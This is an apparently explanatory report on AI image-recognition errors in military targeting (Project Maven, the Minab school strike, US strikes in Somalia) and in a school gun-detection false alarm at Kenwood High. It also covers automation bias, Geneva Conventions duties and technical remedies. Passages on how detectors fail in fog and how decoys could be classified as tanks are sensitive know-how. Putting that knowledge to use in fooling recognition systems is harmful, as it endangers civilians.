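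The geographer Craig Jones said in March that he could not rule out that AI had identified the school as a military target, TRT World reports. Later reporting has not supported this, and Zee News states that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the language model Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but no published account shows that the school was one of them.

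### What officials have found about Minab

The only published official finding comes from a UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack, a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission concluded that US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. The mission considered this worse than negligence because it believed the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

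Most other accounts do not mention a commander. An old record that listed the building as military and a new report that a commander was there could have reinforced each other, but this is a guess. The mission's finding is about the duty to verify a target, and it would apply whether the wrong information came from a database, an analyst or a model.

The Pentagon assigned its own investigation of the Iran school strike to a general from outside CENTCOM. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the US elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Until the report is released, the public evidence of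 overreliance on AI comes from unnamed officials and second-hand summaries of what they said.

### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

Single cases cannot show whether AI has made strikes more or less harmful overall. Shabibi and the monitoring group Airwars tried to answer that question by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the figures below, except for deaths per strike, which follow from them:

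| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

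The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. The fractions in the table correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes before and 31 of 153 after. If the strikes were independent and the true risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four.

US policy also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes and used private contractors more. The Intercept (2019) reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump. It linked the looser rules to mistakes and did not mention Maven as a cause.

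Later strike numbers also changed more with the president than with the use of the software. Common Dreams quotes a count by the journalist Dave DeCamp, based on US military data, of 63 strikes in 2019 and 51 during Joe Biden's four years in office. Maven was spreading through the US military in those years. If Maven had been the main reason for the earlier rise, strikes should not have dropped so far.

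It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven in the two years after it arrived. Special operators there initially found the software useless and disconnected it, as described in the first section. A comparison that begins in December 2017 counts every later strike as "after Maven", including any carried out while the software was disconnected.

The main source of the casualty records also changed in 2019, in the middle of the "after" period. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on earlier strikes. More thorough recording from 2019 could have raised the count of deaths even if the strikes were no more harmful.

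Shabibi acknowledges the policy changes and does not claim that Maven caused the increase. He writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Somalia figures are consistent with the software increasing harm, reducing it slightly or having no effect.

### Does AI make targeting more accurate?

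Shabibi concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced civilian harm. A Palantir spokesperson told him and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no data.

The figures Maven's supporters give are mostly about speed. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. For Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. These figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

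People misidentify targets without software too, so there is room for improvement. In July 2016, before Project Maven existed, US special operations forces bombed three supposed Islamic State "staging areas" near Tokhar in Syria and reported 85 fighters killed. They had hit houses, according to Azmat Khan's reporting for The New York Times, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) examined thousands of incidents to find errors that AI might prevent. It describes a pilot who wrongly linked information about a threat to a place where civilians and friendly troops were, and attacked it. Software that compared the threat's position with that place might have caught the error. Such examples show how AI could reduce harm, but not that Maven has done so.

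In the best-known comparison, the 2024 figures discussed earlier, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts. According to Bot Mutiny, Manson's book reports that the first models' accuracy sometimes fell below 10% in unfamiliar terrain. But these figures count objects in images, and people could still have corrected the labels before a strike. A fair test would compare misidentifications per strike with and without the software, under the same rules of engagement and for similar targets.

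AI could make strikes more accurate and still lead to more deaths if it also increases the number of strikes. Suppose 10 of every 100 strikes hit the wrong target and software reduces this to 7. If the software also helps the military carry out 240 strikes in the time it used to need for 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to about 17. A military could therefore be right that AI is more accurate even if a monitoring group correctly counts more dead civilians.

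### Why a confirmed case is so hard to find

To confirm that software misidentified a target, an investigator would need the image it processed, the label and score it produced, a record of what the operators saw and decided, and independent proof of what the object was. To attribute the error to weather, the investigator would also need further evidence, such as a test showing that the same software labels the same object correctly in clear images. In Barisha, the public has only a survivor's testimony and a brief description of the detection. In Minab, there is ample proof that the building was a school, but no public record of any model's output about it.

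The US military may not be able to tell which software was used for a particular strike. Airwars investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student, in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He died when a US strike hit a parked car a few metres from him on the night of 2 February 2024. US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria that night, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said afterwards that computer vision had helped to find targets.

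The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. A spokesperson told Airwars that nothing indicated AI was used at any point in the targeting process. The military then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. It is hard to see how the military could have ruled out the use of AI without knowing that.

Al-Rawi's case does not show that a target was misidentified either. He was standing near the car, so the attackers may have identified their intended target correctly and either not noticed him or disregarded him. Nobody has published what the attackers believed the car was.

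Official assessments of civilian harm usually do not cover whether an AI system misidentified the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of these assessments and found that they address whether a strike harmed civilians, but not the technology used to choose the target.

Many errors go unacknowledged because the first official report counts the dead as enemies. On 1 April 2018, a US strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. The military announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, and corrected this only a year later, according to The Intercept (2019). The Pentagon's investigation, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the attackers had followed standard procedures. The strike took place about four months after Maven arrived in Somalia, but the timing alone does not show that anyone used Maven for it.

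As of early 2020, the El Buur deaths were the only civilian casualties that the US military had acknowledged in more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). An error that the military does not recognise will not prompt it to check what the software reported.

Human approval can further hide the software's role in an error. If a model labels a tractor as a launcher and an analyst confirms it, the strike file may record only that an analyst identified a launcher. A later reviewer would attribute the error to the analyst. Critics or officials can also wrongly blame AI for a decision that people made from an inaccurate record.

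Bad weather makes evidence of a misidentification even harder to recover. Journalists who visit a strike site can interview survivors and photograph the wreckage, but they cannot see how the target looked to the sensor through fog from several kilometres away. Weather records can confirm the fog, but not whether it changed how the system classified the target. An autonomous drone's explosion may also destroy the computer that held the images.

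The air-defence cases in the previous section left better evidence. In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the aircraft belonged to the shooter's own military or an ally, so nobody could plausibly claim they were enemy missiles. The operators survived, and investigators could examine their equipment. After a strike on a village or a lone vehicle, the military often disputes who the victims were, and people who knew them cannot obtain its sensor recordings.

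## How does a recognition error become an armed response?

Armed forces rarely publish the images, alerts and messages behind a strike. The most complete public record of a recognition error that ended with drawn guns comes from an American school, where a state inspector could examine evidence of this kind.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. The school district uses Omnilert software to search its security camera images for guns, and the software flagged him.

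Two groups of people review such a detection. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and decide whether to forward it. The district's safety staff then validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should act, as The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, explains. Principals receive alerts only for their information. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gave this timeline:

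| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarises their claims, on which no court has ruled. According to the complaint, at least six police cars came, and officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no gun.

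The complaint also claims that the software's confidence was 90% and that Omnilert's reviewers approved the image. A company spokesperson confirmed the approval in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, saying that the image closely resembled a gun and that staff had verified and forwarded it within seconds. But Allen said the picture an officer showed him looked like a bag of crisps, according to The Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system*.

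The report by Maryland's inspector general for education helps explain the 11 minutes between the cancellation and the principal's call. The Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, 10 of them in the police department. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and zoomed in on the student's hand. The cancellation came in a separate text, which investigators said someone zooming in on a phone could miss. The principal said she noticed it only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained principals to use the system, but investigators could not confirm this because nobody gave them attendance records.

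A lawyer for the students says the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If she did, she trusted the software more than the people who had cleared the image. But the inspector found that she missed the message, which points instead to a badly designed notification system. She also seemed unsure about the object, writing that it "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, citing Ars Technica. Within minutes, officers were responding to a person "with a weapon".

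The district's timeline and the inspector's report place the cancellation before the search, but CBS News' later story *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places it afterward, which would mean that nobody caught the error in time.

### What did the software mistake for a gun?

The inspector's report attributes the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, although the software is usually described as having mistaken a crisp bag for a gun. Allen was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it extended slightly beyond his fingers. According to The Banner, Omnilert instead blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image.

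Both explanations can be true, because a detector scores a patch of pixels that includes the hand, the bag and the light falling on them. The alert came about 40 minutes after sunset. Nobody appears to have published a test of the same pose in daylight or with an empty hand, so it is unclear how much the lighting contributed.

The inspector found no racial bias, partly because the software does not consider a person's race. Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part. The inspector's reasoning does not settle the matter, because face recognition software can make more errors on some groups than others without being told anyone's race. Comparing false alerts for people with different skin tones would provide better evidence.

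The district still used Omnilert in all its schools in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). The company apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled.

### "Over 99% false"

The students' lawsuit cites the inspector's report as finding that more than 99% of Omnilert alerts in the county's schools were false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. The Banner describes the finding differently, reporting that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. These descriptions are not equivalent, because an alert about a school police officer's own gun would be a correct detection but would not require a call.

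If the lawsuit's version is right, 99% of the alerts were false. The false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless people or images that the software wrongly flags, can still be tiny. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. At that rate, each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector counted would produce a false alert about once every two years. If the software examined one image per second from each camera, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would process about 821 million images a day and wrongly flag about one in 68 million.

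Almost all the alerts can still be false because guns so rarely appear in front of school cameras, which is the base-rate effect described in the section on confidence. The 99% figure also does not measure how many guns the system misses. CBS News reports that Omnilert failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Better recognition of look-alikes would not have prevented this false negative, because a camera cannot record a gun that is out of sight.

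Baltimore County had another false alarm a few weeks after Kenwood. Police searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

In December 2025, software from a different company, ZeroEyes, mistook a clarinet for a gun at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. The Washington Post reported that a student in a military-style costume had been carrying the instrument like a rifle. ZeroEyes also has people check each detection. They accepted the software's mistake, as the other company's reviewers had in the Kenwood case, and passed the detection on. The school went into lockdown.

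### From a label to an action

A similar chain can lead from a wrong label to a military strike, although armed forces differ in how they divide up the work:

| Step | At Kenwood | In a strike, for example | What the next person may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Software labels a hand and its contents a gun | Software labels a tractor a launcher | Other labels with similar scores |
| Alert | Fifteen people receive an image | A box appears on an analyst's screen | How reliable the score is |
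| Review | Company staff approve the alert, then officials cancel it | An analyst confirms the launcher | How sure the reviewer was |
| Transmission | Principal to school officer to precinct to patrol | Analyst to target list to aircrew | Doubts and later corrections |
| Action | Officers draw guns | The crew releases a weapon | – |

Messages often get shorter as people pass them on. An analyst may see an object that was photographed through haze and labelled "launcher" with a score of 0.62, but that could also be a lorry. The aircrew may receive only the word "launcher" and a set of coordinates.

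Corrections can get lost even when the original message gets through. At Kenwood, the cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert, but the principal's report did not go through the alert system. The inspector warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once police become involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The analyst's note about the Minab school also never reached the target database.

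Repetition can also make a single error look like independent evidence. A patrol officer may hear of an armed person from a dispatcher, who heard it from a school officer, who heard it from the principal, when all of them depend on the same picture. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, and it is a danger whenever several units report a target without saying that they relied on the same detection.

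The people who decide whether to fire may have no time to repeat the earlier checks. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute. Police who believe they are facing a gun may have only seconds, and a frightened person's reaction can appear to confirm the threat. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that, according to the complaint, an officer thanked the Kenwood students for not running, which he said "would have been a real problem".

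The officers may have had a chance to check before they arrived. The complaint alleges that they had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence should raise doubts. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

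*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser appeared to be.

People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. People's use of the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the study does not show how often a trained air-defence crew would make the same mistake.

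In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues studied a task closer to a drone strike. Participants briefly saw images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave random advice. When the advice contradicted their identification, participants reversed it in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

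Random advice reduces accuracy when the person receiving it is usually right. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the robot disagrees at random half the time. Among 100 decisions, the robot will contradict 35 correct answers and 15 wrong ones. If the person defers to the robot in 60% of those disagreements, 21 correct answers become wrong and nine wrong answers become right, so accuracy falls from 70% to 58%.

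Professional experience only partly protects people from automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. This study may be a better guide to military image analysis than the student experiments, because the participants were specialists reading the kind of image they see at work.

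People can also become too ready to dismiss alerts. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in artificial images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and about 30% when one image in 100 did. A school official who cancels dozens of harmless alerts could likewise get used to cancelling them and miss a real gun.

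Automation bias explains only part of what happened at Kenwood. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, as saying that people "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment". Omnilert's staff may have done so when they approved the image, or they may have made their own mistake. The district's reviewers rejected the software's identification within two minutes. The patrol officers acted on a report from people and may not have known at first that it had started with software.

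### When the reviewer sees the same picture

The section on confidence described a hypothetical detector that examines 1,000 vehicles, ten of them military, and produces nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones. A human reviewer can remove many of the false alerts. If the reviewer keeps all nine correct alerts, the results are:

| Reviewer | False alerts left | Share of remaining alerts that are correct |
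|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 15% |
| Rejects 60% of false alerts | 20 | 31% |
| Rejects 90% of false alerts | 5 | 64% |

The same reviewer could reject 90% of false alerts on a clear day and 60% in fog. Suppose that in clear air, 45 of the 50 falsely flagged pictures show some sign that the vehicle is harmless, such as an open cargo bed with crates in it, and that in fog only 30 do. A reviewer who spots every sign will still pass five false alerts in clear air and 20 in fog. Fog may also produce more false alerts, and may lead the reviewer to reject some real launchers.

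Multiplying the software's error rate by the reviewer's gives the combined error rate if the reviewer's rate was measured on the software's own false alerts from the same conditions. For example, if the software wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles and a reviewer lets through 10% of those, 0.5% of civilian vehicles are still treated as targets after review. If the 10% came from a test on ordinary civilian vehicles, the 0.5% estimate is probably too low, because the software's false alerts tend to be the vehicles that look most like targets.

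Adding a second reviewer has the same limit. If each reviewer independently lets through 10% of false alerts, an average of 0.5 out of every 50 will get past both. But if five of those 50 come from pictures that would look like launchers to anyone, all five will probably get past both reviewers.

A second human review can still help, as it did at Kenwood, where the district's reviewers rejected an alert that Omnilert's staff had just approved. It is unclear from the published accounts why the two groups disagreed, or whether the district's staff had more video or knew the site better.

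Even a careful analyst cannot identify an object if the image lacks the necessary information. Baltimore County Public Schools' *May 21, 2024, Community Update* (2024) states that a camera view cannot show whether an item is a real gun or a look-alike. An analyst likewise cannot count a tank's road wheels if the image has too few pixels to show them. The analyst's review may then increase confidence in the software's answer without adding evidence.

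### When nobody reviews the label

An autonomous weapon can attack an object as soon as its detector labels it a target. Suppose a drone uses the hypothetical detector above, with the low threshold chosen for an analyst, and attacks the first vehicle the detector reports. If the drone encounters the vehicles in random order, the chance that it attacks a civilian one is 50 in 59, or about 85%. A threshold that is reasonable for an analyst's display can therefore be indefensible for a weapon.

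People still make important decisions, but they make them before the weapon starts searching. They choose the area, the time of day, the list of targets, the recognition threshold and how long the weapon may search. These limits can prevent software errors. For example, the weapon cannot mistake a civilian vehicle for a target if none can enter the search area. At Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, people had chosen a petrol station in advance.

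Without human review, the same mistake can also recur across many weapons. Reviewers differ in what they notice, as Kenwood showed, but a hundred drones running the same model will tend to make the same mistake about the same tractor in similar conditions. An update sent after the first attack will not reach drones that have lost radio contact.

On the other hand, removing people removes some of the failures in the Kenwood chain, because there is no operator to overlook a text message or fire to save their own life. It also removes a person who might recognise a mistake that the software cannot, and that loss may outweigh the advantages.

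### What must an attacker do in case of doubt?

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

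Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The law of war does not apply to police at an American school, but Kenwood illustrates that a cancellation works only if it reaches the person with the weapon.

The protocol does not say how much doubt triggers the presumption in Article 50 that a person is a civilian. When ratifying the protocol, the United Kingdom declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. A confidence score cannot settle whether there is enough doubt, because a score of 0.9 for "launcher" may be badly calibrated, and a score of 0.9 for "person" does not show whether that person is a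 civilian.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, although many of its rules also apply as customary law. Earlier versions of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual denied that there was a general legal presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision instructs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

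The public record does not show what the commander of the 2019 strike near Barisha knew about the men beyond the detected vehicle. If he knew nothing else, Article 50 would have required him to treat them as civilians, but the United States was not a party to the treaty.

### Can a machine meet these rules?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2009) argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* that machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers. He reasons that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself, that fear or anger will not distort its judgement, and that it could combine information from several sensors faster than a person can.

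The lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue more narrowly in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that some could operate lawfully where civilians are few or absent, such as in remote deserts or on the high seas. They also expect engineers to be able to design weapons that account for doubt and hold fire unless the evidence is strong enough.

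Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (2012) reject this optimism in *Losing Humanity*. They imagine a frightened mother running after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. They argue that a person could understand her fear and see that the children are playing, while a machine might detect only someone running towards it and two armed people.

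The International Committee of the Red Cross (2021), in *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest. Part of its argument applies however accurate the weapons are, because the law places its duties on people, who must make the judgements it requires and answer for them.

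Defenders of autonomous weapons generally agree that people remain responsible. The disagreement is over whether a commander can do enough before launch, by testing the weapon and limiting where and when it searches, or whether someone must check the particular target just before the attack.

Kenwood weakens the comparison in *Losing Humanity*, because human officers with drawn guns also misread an ordinary scene. A more basic problem with the case for built-in doubt is that a weapon can hold fire in uncertain cases only if its confidence score falls when it is likely to be wrong. The 2021 Air Force test and several of the tests in darkness and bad weather, described in the section on confidence, showed that scores can stay high when accuracy drops.

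Schmitt and Thurnher's argument is strongest for a weapon that searches for warships in an area already checked for other vessels. It is much weaker for vehicles that civilians also use, and weaker still for people, whose protection may depend on what they are doing. A commander sending an autonomous drone to find launchers in a farming district cannot rule out before launch that it will encounter a tracked tractor.

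## Which remedies reduce these errors, and how far?

Engineers can train a model on better pictures, add a second sensor, adjust the threshold or let the system leave an object unidentified. Commanders and governments can restrict where and when a weapon searches. More training pictures have brought the largest measured gains, but mostly on sharp close-ups. No public test appears to measure how far any remedy reduces wrongful attacks in bad weather.

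### More training pictures

Training on real pictures of targets in fog, rain and snow is the obvious remedy for distribution shift, but few such pictures exist. Even for civilian traffic, the collections are small. DAWN, a set of road photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, has 1,027 images, and another set, taken in real fog, has 101.

Simulated fog is an imperfect substitute for real fog in training. Taylor and colleagues list a study in which training on simulated fog raised a detector's average precision for cars from 30.5% to 35.3%, measured on only 33 photographs. In another, a detector that learned to correct haze and colour before searching for objects scored 37.1% in real fog, compared with 30.8% for the same type of detector trained on the same pictures without correction.

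A large gain in simulated fog can disappear in real fog. A third method raised a detector's score in simulated fog from 23.4% to 42.3%. When Taylor and colleagues tested the method in real fog, the detector scored 20.4% with it and apparently 21.4% without it.

Software can also generate pictures of the vehicles themselves. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, used a diffusion model called FLUX to make extra training pictures of 15 types of military vehicle.

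FLUX had seen too few military scenes to draw particular vehicles reliably. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on for each type, using 8 or 24 real photographs, and had it generate 150 new pictures. In a second version, FLUX also received the vehicle's outline from a 3D computer model, which fixed its pose and the viewing angle. The researchers also tried pictures rendered directly from the 3D models. These are the detector's mAP scores on 449 real photographs:

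| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and generated from text | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and generated with outlines | 76.0% | 88.2% |
| Real and rendered | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Real, rendered and generated with outlines | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Pictures generated from text added 8 points when there were eight real photographs per type and about 3 points when there were 24. Rendered pictures added more, about 15 and 5 points respectively, but they require a 3D model of every vehicle. Sixteen more real photographs per type added 20.2 points, slightly more than the 19.8 points from the best mix of artificial pictures. The researchers also used 150 other real photographs to choose the best version of each detector, so even the eight-photograph setting relied on more than eight per type.

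This test provides little evidence about weather or harmless look-alikes. Most of its photographs are close-ups, and the results are not split by weather. All 15 types are military, so the test could not show whether the detector would mistake a tractor for a tank. FLUX also failed to follow some instructions, such as to show a vehicle partly hidden behind boulders. If asked for a tank in a snowstorm, it would base the snowstorm on those in its training pictures, which may look different from one seen through a particular military camera.

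Labelled pictures of tractors and civilian lorries would address look-alikes more directly. Engineers would first have to find out which harmless objects their own system confuses with targets.

### A second sensor

A second sensor can supply information that the first one lacks. The hypothetical detector in the section on confidence examined 1,000 vehicles, ten of them military, and produced nine correct alerts and about 50 false ones. Suppose a radar with the same error rates examines the same vehicles, and the system reports only those that both sensors flag. If their errors are independent, about eight military vehicles and two or three civilian ones remain, and the share of correct alerts rises from 15% to about 77%.

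Look-alikes can worsen this result. If 20 of the 50 falsely flagged vehicles also return echoes like a launcher's, at least 20 false alerts remain, and at most 29% of alerts are correct.

A system can instead report anything that either sensor flags, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. Bad weather limits this benefit too. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of targets on ordinary days and 60% in storms, and one day in ten is stormy. Each then misses 10.5% overall. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same target 1.1% of the time. The correct figure is 3.8%, because both sensors fail more often in storms, when they both miss 36% of targets.

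One storm can affect several sensors at once in different ways. Wet snow can hide parts of a truck from a camera, scatter a laser scanner's pulses, weaken the truck's thermal contrast and change the radar echo from the ground. Thick fog can make a thermal camera ineffective, as well as an ordinary one, because many fog droplets are about as large as the wavelengths the thermal camera records, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre.

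*DinoRADE* (2026), a study of road traffic, favours combining radar with a camera, because radar keeps working in bad weather and the camera adds fine detail. But it notes that many such systems have been tested only on data without severe fog or snow. Those tested in bad weather mostly looked for vehicles, so there is less evidence about pedestrians.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also finds few systematic tests of established systems that combine sensors. It describes a training method in which engineers randomly switch off sensors so that the network learns to work when some are missing. This could help if snow covers a camera lens, but not if a storm has degraded every sensor.

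Radar did much better than a camera in the fog and snow tests described earlier, but radar recognition systems also make errors when the ground is wet or the viewing angle changes. Zhou and colleagues still consider such systems difficult to use in real operations.

### A threshold for each kind of weather

Lowering the threshold in bad weather recovers some of the objects a detector would otherwise miss. In their November 2026 study, Taylor and colleagues used a method called conformal risk control to decide how far to lower it. For each kind of weather, engineers collect n labelled images. They calculate the share of objects that the detector misses in each image at a threshold t, and average these shares to get R(t). They then choose the highest threshold for which

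n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the largest acceptable share of missed objects, which the study set at 20%. The formula includes a safety margin that grows as the sample shrinks. With 99 images, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of objects in the sample, and with nine images, at most 11.1%. With three or fewer, no threshold qualifies.

The method guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most 20%, if the image comes from the same conditions as the sample. On the DAWN photographs, a separate threshold for each kind of weather kept average misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in all of them. A single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Keeping misses this low also produced the false positives described earlier, up to 6.2 per image on DAWN and up to 117 per image at night in another collection.

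The system also has to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate it from the camera image, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. If engineers group light and thick fog together, the system can stay within 20% on average and still miss far more in the thickest fog.

More importantly, the guarantee does not cover misidentification. The researchers treated cars, trucks and other vehicles as one class, so a truck labelled as a car counts as found. Separate thresholds also had no clear advantage over a single one when the researchers penalised both misses and false alarms, with a total penalty between 0.98 and 1.03 times as high.

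For an autonomous weapon, a limit on how often it reports harmless objects as targets would matter more. The same mathematics could provide one, but a limit of one in 1,000 would require at least 999 labelled images of harmless objects for each kind of weather, even if the system made no errors on any of them.

### Declining to answer

A system can also label an object "unknown" if it differs too much from the training pictures. One method measures the object's distance from the known classes in feature space. In the earlier example with two features, tanks lay near (0.8, 0.9) and a tracked tractor lay about 0.22 away. If nearly all the tanks in training were within 0.15 of their centre, engineers could set the limit there, and the system would label the tractor "unknown". But it would also label a snow-covered tank at a distance of 0.2 "unknown", and it would still classify a good decoy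 at 0.1 as a tank.

Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to unfamiliar objects by asking a person or acting more cautiously. They had vision-language models choose a vehicle's name from a list that included the option "novel". They scored the answers by accuracy, which does not show how often a model called a familiar vehicle "novel" or gave an unfamiliar one a familiar name.

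Their detector could locate unfamiliar vehicles, but its confidence scores for them were often only a few hundredths or thousandths. An ordinary threshold would have discarded these vehicles before a person could look at them. The researchers avoided this by having the detector search for "vehicle" and a second model choose the name.

A system that gives no answer in some cases may report little when people need it most. In Ferdous's test with severe simulated glare, the larger model made no errors but gave no answer for 56 of 100 photographs.

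A refusal to identify an object also protects people only if whoever receives it treats "unknown" as a reason to hold fire. An analyst can wait for another image, and engineers can design an autonomous weapon to fly on. But a ship's crew expecting a missile may treat it as a reason to fire. In the Gettysburg case, the jets appeared as "unknown" and the crew took them for a threat.

### Finding the scenes where a classifier fails

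A good average can hide a scene in which a classifier usually fails. Engineers look for such scenes by going through the errors one by one, which takes a long time. In September 2026, Alblas and colleagues, also at TNO, tested a way to automate this work. Their method has five steps:

1. The classifier labels a set of test pictures, and the researchers record which answers are right.
2. A CLIP-type model calculates each picture's features.
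3. The researchers subtract the average features of the vehicle's class from each picture's features, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. A clustering program groups pictures whose remaining features are similar.
5. GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model, looks at ten pictures from each group and describes what they share in up to five words.

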